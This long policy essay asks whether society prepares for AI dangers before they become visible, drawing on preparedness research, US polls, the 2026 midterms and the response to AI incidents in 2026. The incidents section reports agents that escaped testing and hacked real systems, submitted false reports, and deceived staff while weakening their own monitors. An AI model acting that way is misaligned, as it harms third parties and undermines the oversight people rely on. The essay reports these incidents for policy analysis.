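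This history supports part of the strong version, because South Korea had years of warning and a formal plan but reformed its system only after people had died. It is also evidence against the strong version, because the new test-kit power was in use more than three years before a previously unseen virus arrived, and it worked. Other things helped, including a public already used to wearing masks. But each country was prepared for the new disease only to the extent that the disease called for the same response as the old disaster. If AI is similar, a government that learns to handle fraud by AI will be better prepared for other problems that require quick detection and tracing, but not much better prepared for a model that escapes its developer's control.

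### Preparing without a forecast

Some preparation doesn't require knowing which system is coming. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change what AI can do, or who gets it, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from whatever AI exists. They divide adaptation by when it takes effect. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which prevents some attempts. It can train staff to spot the emails and limit access to sensitive files, so fewer attempts succeed. And it can plant false documents on its servers, so a successful theft does less damage.

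Many of the measures Bernardi and colleagues give as examples would be useful even without advanced AI. Backup power makes a hospital safer from an AI-assisted attack on the grid, but also from storms and ordinary hackers. Other measures depend more on foresight. The researchers describe adaptation as a cycle that starts with a threat model, an account of how a particular AI system could lead to a particular harm, and they say early information makes threat models more accurate. Nobody has as good a threat model for unfamiliar dangers, such as gradually handing important decisions over to AI, as for phishing.

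To avoid predicting which crisis is most likely, Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 varied scenarios covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. They asked what a government would have to be able to do in each. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers tomorrow, someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and someone would need the legal power to have the computers shut down. An ability needed in many scenarios is worth building even if no single scenario is likely.

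They have tried the method on 13 of the 65 abilities on their list. They judged that a competent government could not develop 12 of the 13 in time without specific preparation, and that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 of the 13 at once. They rated existing institutions as better able to handle biological and cyber crises. Coordinating institutions, at home and abroad, ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities, except one that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis.

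Mengesha and colleagues rated the abilities themselves, with at most two people rating each one, and they treat the results as tentative. If the finding about improvisation is even roughly right, it is a reason not to wait until the danger is visible to prepare. The team recommends starting with steps that would take few resources, such as naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators would work. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House showing that officials built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

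Insurance is another way to prepare for events that haven't happened. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would be rough, but working them out would require specifying what could go wrong and who would pay. The terrorism precedent was itself a response to a disaster, since Congress intervened in the terrorism insurance market after the attacks of September 2001.

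Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the broadest case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organization. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think aligning models or restricting access to them will be enough. They call resilience the most neglected defense. They also argue that the speed at which people and organizations change, more than the technology itself, will limit how fast AI transforms society.

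If organizations adopt AI slowly, society has more time to prepare than the pace of new models suggests. But the same slowness also delays preparation. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt useful AI may take just as long to replace vulnerable software, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for the hospital to replace it. The argument that society has extra time is strongest for harms that depend on organizations adopting AI, such as lost jobs, and weaker for harms that a few people, or a model acting alone, could cause.

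### What lasts and what decays

Among early preparations, legal powers last best. South Korea's clause on test kits needed no upkeep between outbreaks, and the privacy law that Italy used against ChatGPT had by then been in force for almost five years. Definitions and units of measurement also last fairly well, because revising them is easier than inventing them in a hurry.

Preparations that depend on people or on assumptions about the threat decay faster. The US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues note that these kept shaping its list of needed abilities long after the threats had changed. American officials handed out most of the N95 masks in the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Expertise in AI probably decays even faster, because the technology changes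 within months and companies can hire specialists away from government at several times the salary. Regular use, such as South Korea's simulations, slows the decay, but it costs money every year, and voters seldom reward spending on preparedness.

Other parts of readiness seem to need a visible system, or at least a similar one. Researchers can design a test for self-copying before any model can copy itself, but they can't tell whether the test works until they run it on one that can. Officials can agree to measure computation, but they need real models to decide where to set the threshold. And in none of the examples here did a legislature impose large costs on an industry because of a capability that nobody had seen. The embryo limit and the laser ban came early partly because they cost little.

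The strong version is therefore wrong about expertise, measurement and legal powers, and close to right about expensive rules. Early preparation can also shorten the response once a danger appears, which the moderate version leaves out. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* estimates that, after adjusting for missing deaths and age, each additional 10 percent on the health security index was associated with a death rate about 16 percent lower in the first 100 days after a country's first case, but only 10 percent lower after 300 days. Less prepared countries may have partly caught up by learning during the pandemic, but they would not have time to do so if an AI system did most of its damage in the first few weeks.

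## Did the public come to understand AI as it improved?

Public understanding, the third part of readiness, is harder to observe and to build in advance than definitions and legal powers, which a government can write years before it needs them. Surveys are the main evidence, and they measure four things: awareness (whether people have heard of AI), concern (whether it worries them), knowledge (whether their beliefs about it are true) and priority (how much it counts when they vote). Among Americans, awareness, concern and priority have all risen since 2021, at different times and for partly different reasons. There is much less evidence that knowledge has also risen.

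Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend, as Our World in Data points out. The poll series below are all American, and people in other countries may have reacted differently.

### Awareness climbed and concern jumped

Pew Research Center asks Americans how much they have heard or read about AI, and whether its growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The awareness figures below come from Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), and the concern figures come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

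| Percentage of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard "a lot" about AI | – | 26 | 33 | 40 | 47 | 48 |
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| More concerned, ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| More concerned, ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Public awareness of AI rose steadily from 2022 to 2025, by 7 points a year. It then almost stopped rising, though Pew removed a short introduction from the question in 2026, which may have affected that year's figure. Concern jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and has barely changed since.

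Public concern grew much faster once ordinary people could use a chatbot, which fits the weak version of the claim about readiness. But concern then stayed flat for three years while AI systems improved enormously, which fits it badly. If people became more worried with each new ability they saw, concern should have kept rising, since it was still low enough to rise much further. The public also didn't need ChatGPT to start worrying, because job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern in 2021.

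Although total concern has stayed flat since 2023, it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Changes this large are probably not due to chance, though a change of a few points in one age group could be.

Young adults use chatbots heavily, and they may have grown warier of AI because they learned what it can do. But they are also starting their careers, and the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years. A graduate who can't find work may come to dislike AI without learning anything new about it.

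Other pollsters found different timing, so the date when Americans appear to have turned against AI depends on the poll. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. Pew's measure of concern hardly moved over roughly the same period. According to Semafor, a yearly poll by Gallup and Bentley University showed attitudes improving for two years before they worsened in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The polls asked different questions, and people can expect AI to harm society without feeling more concerned about it in daily life.

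### Extinction and jobs

The broad questions don't show what people are afraid of, but YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In the spring of 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults and found that 43 percent were. The figure fell to 36 percent at the end of 2024, then rose to 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June.

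These readings show neither a single lasting jump nor a steady rise. The lowest came two years after ChatGPT's release, when the best models were far more capable than those of early 2023. There is no reading from before ChatGPT, so the series can't show whether the chatbot created this fear, but it does show that the fear did not grow as the systems improved, at least up to mid-2025. The fear may instead follow the news, since prominent researchers were warning about extinction in the spring of 2023, or two years of using harmless chatbots may have reassured people. The second explanation would count against the view that releasing models teaches the public about danger.

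Fear for jobs fits the premise better, though it has grown slowly. McClain and Park report that 71 percent of Americans surveyed by Pew in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Far fewer workers fear for their own jobs. Polls by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 24 percent of employed adults in May 2023 were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 21 percent in April 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026.

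These answers are consistent, because AI could eliminate millions of jobs and still leave most workers with theirs. But the gap of about 40 points suggests that many people expect AI to affect mainly others. That matters politically because people who expect to lose their own jobs have a stronger reason to learn about AI and press for help than people who hold firm opinions but expect only strangers to lose theirs.

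### What people know

Most of the surveys here ask what people feel or expect, so the evidence on what they know is indirect. A pollster could test knowledge directly by asking questions that have right answers, such as whether an AI model has ever broken into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults which technology they first thought of when they thought of AI. Chatbots came first (29 percent), followed by robots and science fiction (8 percent), images and videos (7 percent), and generative AI or language models (6 percent). Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, were not among the categories named by at least 3 percent of people. An expert might also say "chatbots", so this doesn't prove ignorance, but it supports OpenAI's complaint of November 2025 that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and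 better search.

How people use AI is another clue. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that about half of American adults never use a chatbot and only about a quarter use one every day. Most nonusers aren't waiting for a better product. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. Among users, the most common purposes were looking things up and doing tasks at work.

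More than three years after ChatGPT came out, half of American adults said they had never used a chatbot. This is a problem for the argument that releasing an AI system gives society experience of it. Many of these adults encountered AI in other ways, such as through the summaries at the top of search results, which six in ten Americans read. But people learn even less about advanced AI from a search summary than from a chatbot.

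It would help to know whether people who use chatbots have a more accurate picture of what the best systems can do. The available comparisons mostly concern worry, and they conflict:

- In YouGov's survey at the end of 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of everyone, according to MarketingProfs.
- When YouGov asked instead about "a technology" ending the human race, 43 percent of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, almost the same as the 41 percent of all adults.
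- In May 2026, CBS News found young people somewhat less likely than their elders to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that familiarity might explain it. A month later, Pew found adults under 30 just as likely to expect this as people aged 30 to 64.

The first comparison is the most suggestive, but people were rating their own knowledge, and worry could have led to knowledge rather than the reverse, since anyone who is frightened of AI has a reason to read about it. Being more worried also doesn't mean understanding AI more accurately. A person can fear AI because of a film, and a well-informed engineer can be calm because she has studied the safeguards.

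There is one modest sign that people learned something. In March, a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which means they recognized that they had underestimated its pace. In February, about two-thirds told Pew that it was advancing too quickly, and only 2 percent said too slowly. Noticing AI's speed is a useful start, but it does little to help voters judge which dangers deserve attention or which rules would reduce them.

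Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI seems to depend heavily on party. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in it to do so effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans but rose by 20 points to 74 percent among Democrats. Both parties had watched the same AI systems improve, but the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. The change of president explains these opposite shifts much better than anything people had learned about AI.

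### The elections of November 2026

AI had hardly mattered in elections for years, but by the US midterms of 3 November 2026, after a summer of AI incidents, it had become a campaign issue, mostly over data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress.

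Two other polls seem to contradict this. In an NBC poll in October, only 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, described the finding in a webinar reported in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

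Most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. Voters can call several issues major factors when they rate them one at a time, but can name only one when asked for the most important. Someone who voted mainly on the cost of living could therefore still call another issue a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly describes the issue as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial one. American networks have long pooled their exit polls, so the CBS figure may not be independent confirmation.

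It is also uncertain what the 56 percent had in mind. Hendrix describes the item as "AI and data centers", whereas Reason describes it as "AI data centers", as CBS does for its own poll. The figure could include people who worry about AI itself if the first wording is right, but the second wording is mostly about buildings. Under either wording, the figure doesn't distinguish voters who fear a higher electricity bill from those who fear that people will lose control of AI.

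Local results were more decisive. Mills reports that the side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. The votes are good evidence of what people want in places where data centers are already a local issue, but those places don't represent the whole country.

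Claims that AI decided races for Congress are weaker. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that favored accelerating AI. But Republicans in Congress generally supported data centers more than Democrats did, and they had a terrible election for many other reasons. To show that these Republicans lost because they supported AI, one would have to compare them with similar Republicans who had opposed it. Reason mentions a contrary finding, that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set anyone apart.

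### Data centers and the AI inside them

People who oppose data centers mostly cite things they can see or pay for. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, 65 percent of adults opposed an AI data center in their community, with 72 percent citing electricity costs and 64 percent citing water use, according to Texas Scorecard. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites another poll, in which 29 percent said their biggest concern as AI improves was higher electricity costs, 24 percent said blackouts and 21 percent said lost jobs. So more than half chose a problem with the power supply, which would be much the same if the data centers were used for something other than AI.

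Some observers think complaints about data centers reflect broader concerns about technology. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, calls data centers a visible target for efforts to curb the power of technology companies. Persily also argued that broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers, but warned against treating their objections to power and water use as irrational. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Explaining that data centers also run services such as GPS navigation and Netflix persuaded few of them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about anything specific that AI had done than about a world changing faster than they could control.

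Fear of AI probably explains some of the opposition to data centers, but the timing suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026, seven in ten told Gallup that they opposed one in their community. Over roughly the same months, Pew's measure of general concern about AI rose by only 2 points. If the opposition were mainly fear of AI, the two should have risen together. The data center polls asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but it is hard to explain without the buildings themselves and the bills that people associate with them.

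Visibility therefore greatly increased attention to AI, and voters turned some of that attention into binding local rules within about a year. But they had mostly seen chatbots, data centers and electricity bills, rather than what the most advanced models could do. Politicians can satisfy these voters by restricting construction and holding down power prices, without requiring anyone to test a model. Having fewer data centers might slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer, unless companies build elsewhere, but blocking a data center does not make a town better prepared for AI systems that run in other places.

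## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

The AI incidents that began in July 2026 concerned the models themselves, whereas the local votes on data centers concerned buildings and electricity. The incidents are a better test of the premise than ChatGPT was, because they revealed a danger and the disclosures and responses have dates. If society prepares once it can see a danger, it should have been somewhat better prepared by early December.

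### How the danger became public

In mid-July Hugging Face announced on its blog that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company didn't yet know whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that the agent was its own and had escaped from a security test (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In September Google made a similar disclosure, and OpenAI added that its agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites. Early that month Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. The next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. On 12 September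 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), who trace this sequence in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say that public concern moved during the month from cybersecurity to the loss of human control over AI.

In October, Anthropic said its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, submitted a false tip about a homicide in Philadelphia, and avoided a fee for public data on a state government's site. OpenAI reported the same month that agents doing routine coding inside the company had tried to deceive staff and weaken the systems that monitored them. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists these incidents alongside another hack of an Australian government website.

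Lawmakers reacted most strongly to Coxon's resignation, about seven weeks after OpenAI's admission. In August, more than 50 public interest groups urged Congress to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but few members took up the subject. The response to Coxon's resignation was broader than the response to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, and it included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026).

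Congress takes most of August off, which explains part of the delay. A resignation is also easier to follow than a technical report, and that may have mattered. But Coxon, an insider, got people to look at evidence the incidents had supplied, and might have had much less effect without them. In a September letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do.

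### Companies and the White House

The developers acted first. In August OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed its next release, Astra. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run rival laboratories, endorsed Amodei's essay but promised nothing similar. On 25 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, and three days later, citing safety concerns, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

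These decisions were expensive, and no law required OpenAI to make them or prevented it from reversing them. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule. That is a good reason not to rely on a company to stay cautious once public attention has moved on.

Voluntary restraint also ran into a legal problem. Within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the merits of the suit, a company that slows down because a statute requires it doesn't face this accusation.

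President Trump preferred self-policing. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division signed what the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, set up dedicated oversight teams, hire independent auditors and have a committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord acknowledges that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Amodei, standing near the president that day, said that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

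On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its vice chairs come from the Defense Department, the federal personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Trump did not say what powers the force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

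By December the force had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline makes this more than an exhortation, because outsiders can notice if a company misses it. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would apparently break a promise rather than a law. In October, three federal agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. One is to put monitoring systems where the AI agents can't reach them.

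The FTC's inquiry has more legal force. In October the commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on the incidents, their safeguards, their marketing and their privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Like the Italian regulator that acted against ChatGPT in 2023, the FTC could move within months because it was using existing powers. Its motives are harder to judge. Anthropic, then in court against the Pentagon, had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and the news site Axios thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this.

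The administration had begun to prepare for AI's hacking abilities before the public knew of any break-in. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Officials finished the details in early August but kept them secret. The review reportedly covers only closed models that reach a classified threshold for cyberattack skill, and it exempts any model whose parameters the developer publishes. The Commerce Department had also forced Anthropic to take two models offline, a step that five Democratic senators criticized in August for its unclear process. Officials who called for no new laws were therefore willing to intervene case by case. Hashim says a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

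### The bills in Congress and the states

Legislators had already introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The table shows which of the main measures were already in preparation when OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July.

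| Measure | Main purpose | In preparation before 21 July? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Federal testing of advanced AI | Yes, introduced in September 2025 | Not passed |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Federal AI framework | Yes, builds on a bill from the previous Congress | Not passed, after talks stalled in September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Safety plans, transparency and audits | Yes, drawn from a broader bill, though introduced that week | Revised, not passed |
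| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Certified evaluators and registered auditors | Yes, both introduced in February 2025 | Law since September |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits | Yes | Law since July |
| Hawley's liability bill | Liability for reckless design or use of agents | No, announced on 29 September | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release | No | Just introduced |
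| SAFE AI Act | Federal evaluators inside AI companies | No | Discussion draft |

All three state laws in the table started before the incidents, as we would expect from Kingdon's account of policy windows. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that preparation before a danger is visible achieves almost nothing. But we can't conclude that the incidents caused the laws to pass. The Illinois legislature's regular session ends in May, so its members had almost certainly voted before the Hugging Face incident became public.

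The older federal bills mostly dealt with testing and disclosure. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. The original FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats because it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a "kill switch" in powerful models and authority for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Their bill predated Coxon's resignation, and the reaction to him revived interest in it.

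The bills of early December go much further. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of them would override stronger state laws, which Hashim calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. They differ in how much they demand:

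- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent evaluators, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and apply safety standards even to models that a company uses only internally. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve and insist on meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

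The incidents may not fully explain these tougher bills, because Democrats, who were already more inclined to regulate, had also won an election in between. The best evidence that the incidents mattered is a provision in the SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that fits what happened to Hugging Face.

Anthropic had also drafted a bill, which it had been showing confidentially to a few congressional offices before the news site Politico published it in October. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have assessed advanced models and reported imminent risks within 72 hours. According to Lau and colleagues, the department could have asked a court to block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster in which a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond its developer's control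 might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met that test. The bill would also have overridden California's SB 53. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

### States, courts and other governments

California Governor Newsom signed two modest but useful laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September, in the week of Coxon's resignation. They set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The White House accord and several of the bills in Congress rely on competent auditors, and somebody has to decide who counts as one. The laws therefore add to governance capacity, even though they don't limit what developers may build.

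Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits are not required until 2028. By then the models that alarmed legislators in 2026 will be very out of date.

Most of the other AI bills Newsom signed in September dealt with dangers voters already knew about. Seven covered data centers' energy and water use, and others protected children from harmful chatbots or stopped employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone.

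State attorneys general responded directly to the break-ins. Alabama's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and others asked the company to preserve its documents. In September, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protection, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Alabama and Florida have Republican governments and California has a Democratic one, so enforcement followed party lines less closely than the debate in Congress did.

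Lawsuits have an advantage over new legislation because they don't require a vote. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that ordinary liability law was flexible enough to cover AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He was less confident about criminal law. Hacking statutes can require proof of intent, and legislators wrote them for human culprits. Even a successful civil case addresses only one company's past conduct, so lawsuits are a slow way to set safety standards for an industry.

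Abroad, 20 governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, an appeal rather than a treaty, in September. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, also record the introduction of an Australian bill on AI kill switches and data centers, and a third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The Chinese document is weak evidence of a reaction to the incidents, because the first two versions came out in September 2024 and September 2025. The EU could use binding powers against developers that summer, but it had set their start date two years earlier.

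### Why Congress passed no safety law

By early December Congress had passed no binding AI safety law. Lack of attention is unlikely to be the reason. The incidents had been in the news for months, the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for rules, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice. Senator Warner had said in September that Congress never acts without a "holy heck moment", but if the incidents were such a moment, they had not been enough to produce a law.

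It is too early to call this result final. Congress took seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the same interval from July 2026 would end in December 2027. But lack of time was not the only recorded reason for inaction in 2026.

The most important obstacle to regulation was opposition from the White House. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He predicted that AI would do more for the economy than oil or the internet, and said the government already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could slow down voluntarily, but that a moratorium would make America lose its edge to China. Republican senators made the same argument about China at the September hearing.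 Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to devise its own rules first, some of which Congress could then put into law.

The FTC's subpoenas and the states' lawsuits support Trump's point about existing powers, at least for harm that has already happened. The argument about China is a serious objection to a moratorium, but a weaker one to the leading bills of September, which would have required testing, published safety plans or a way to switch a model off. Unless the requirements were very badly designed, a developer could meet all of them without falling far behind a rival.

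Earlier crises support the view that the president's position mattered most. ABC News cites the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic as cases in which Washington moved quickly. In both, a Republican president worked with Democrats in Congress because he wanted a law, whereas the president in 2026 did not want one.

A second comparison, from the same autumn, is the Commerce Department's interim rule on advanced AI chips. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of a major Nvidia customer to be a Chinese intelligence asset. The customer already faced accusations of helping to supply China with restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the department issued the rule on 16 November, 18 days after the Times report. The administration was evidently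 able to regulate AI quickly when it already had the legal power and the problem was China.

The congressional calendar was another obstacle. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the election, and Johnson signaled that it would not act first. Most Senate bills need 60 votes. Senators can skip the usual steps if nobody objects, but Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills this way. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had his own kill-switch bill, which would have left the switch with the companies. He thought a broader law "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely in the weeks after it (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

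Congressional leaders partly chose their calendar, though, and they have changed it for emergencies before. One House Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, asked Johnson to call a special session on AI. Low expectations may also have made Congress less likely to act. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Senator Rick Scott asked, after listing simpler things that Congress had failed to do.

Members also disagreed about what to pass and who should be in charge of it. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over the bill she had been working on with the majority leader, John Thune. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a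 light approach and did not want a weak federal standard to replace state laws.

The rival bills would also have given the work to different departments: Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. Each department answers to different committees in Congress, so a senator who gave up a bill could also lose influence over AI for years. Legislators also had respectable reasons to disagree about the choice of department. Trahan, for example, wanted the work in the Commerce Department so that the public could see it, and feared that it would otherwise disappear into the national security agencies.

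### What the election makes possible

The election of 3 November removed some of these obstacles. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will choose which bills get hearings and votes, and be able to compel companies and officials to testify. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that they will issue many subpoenas.

Democrats still can't pass a safety law alone. Even if all 56 Democratic senators agree, they need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Hawley is an obvious candidate, but other Republicans who have worked on AI bills may want a much weaker law. Trump can also veto whatever passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, which could require as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Without them, a binding law before 2029 depends on what the president will sign. His position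 has moved a little, from calling the danger a hoax in mid-September to setting a deadline for audits by December. But the new bills would let the government block a model's release, and he has not accepted such a power in law.

The Democrats also have to settle who will write the bill. Before the election, Lieu suggested a special House committee on AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled one out. In November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer hasn't said what he thinks of the proposal.

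The new majority will have to divide its time between AI safety and other issues. Its members have also promised to investigate chip sales, data centers, surveillance and Elon Musk, and both chambers spent the first week of December questioning Nvidia's chief executive about China. The states may move faster. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. That could lead to more lawsuits, although many of the winning candidates campaigned on data centers and digital surveillance rather than on models that escape from tests.

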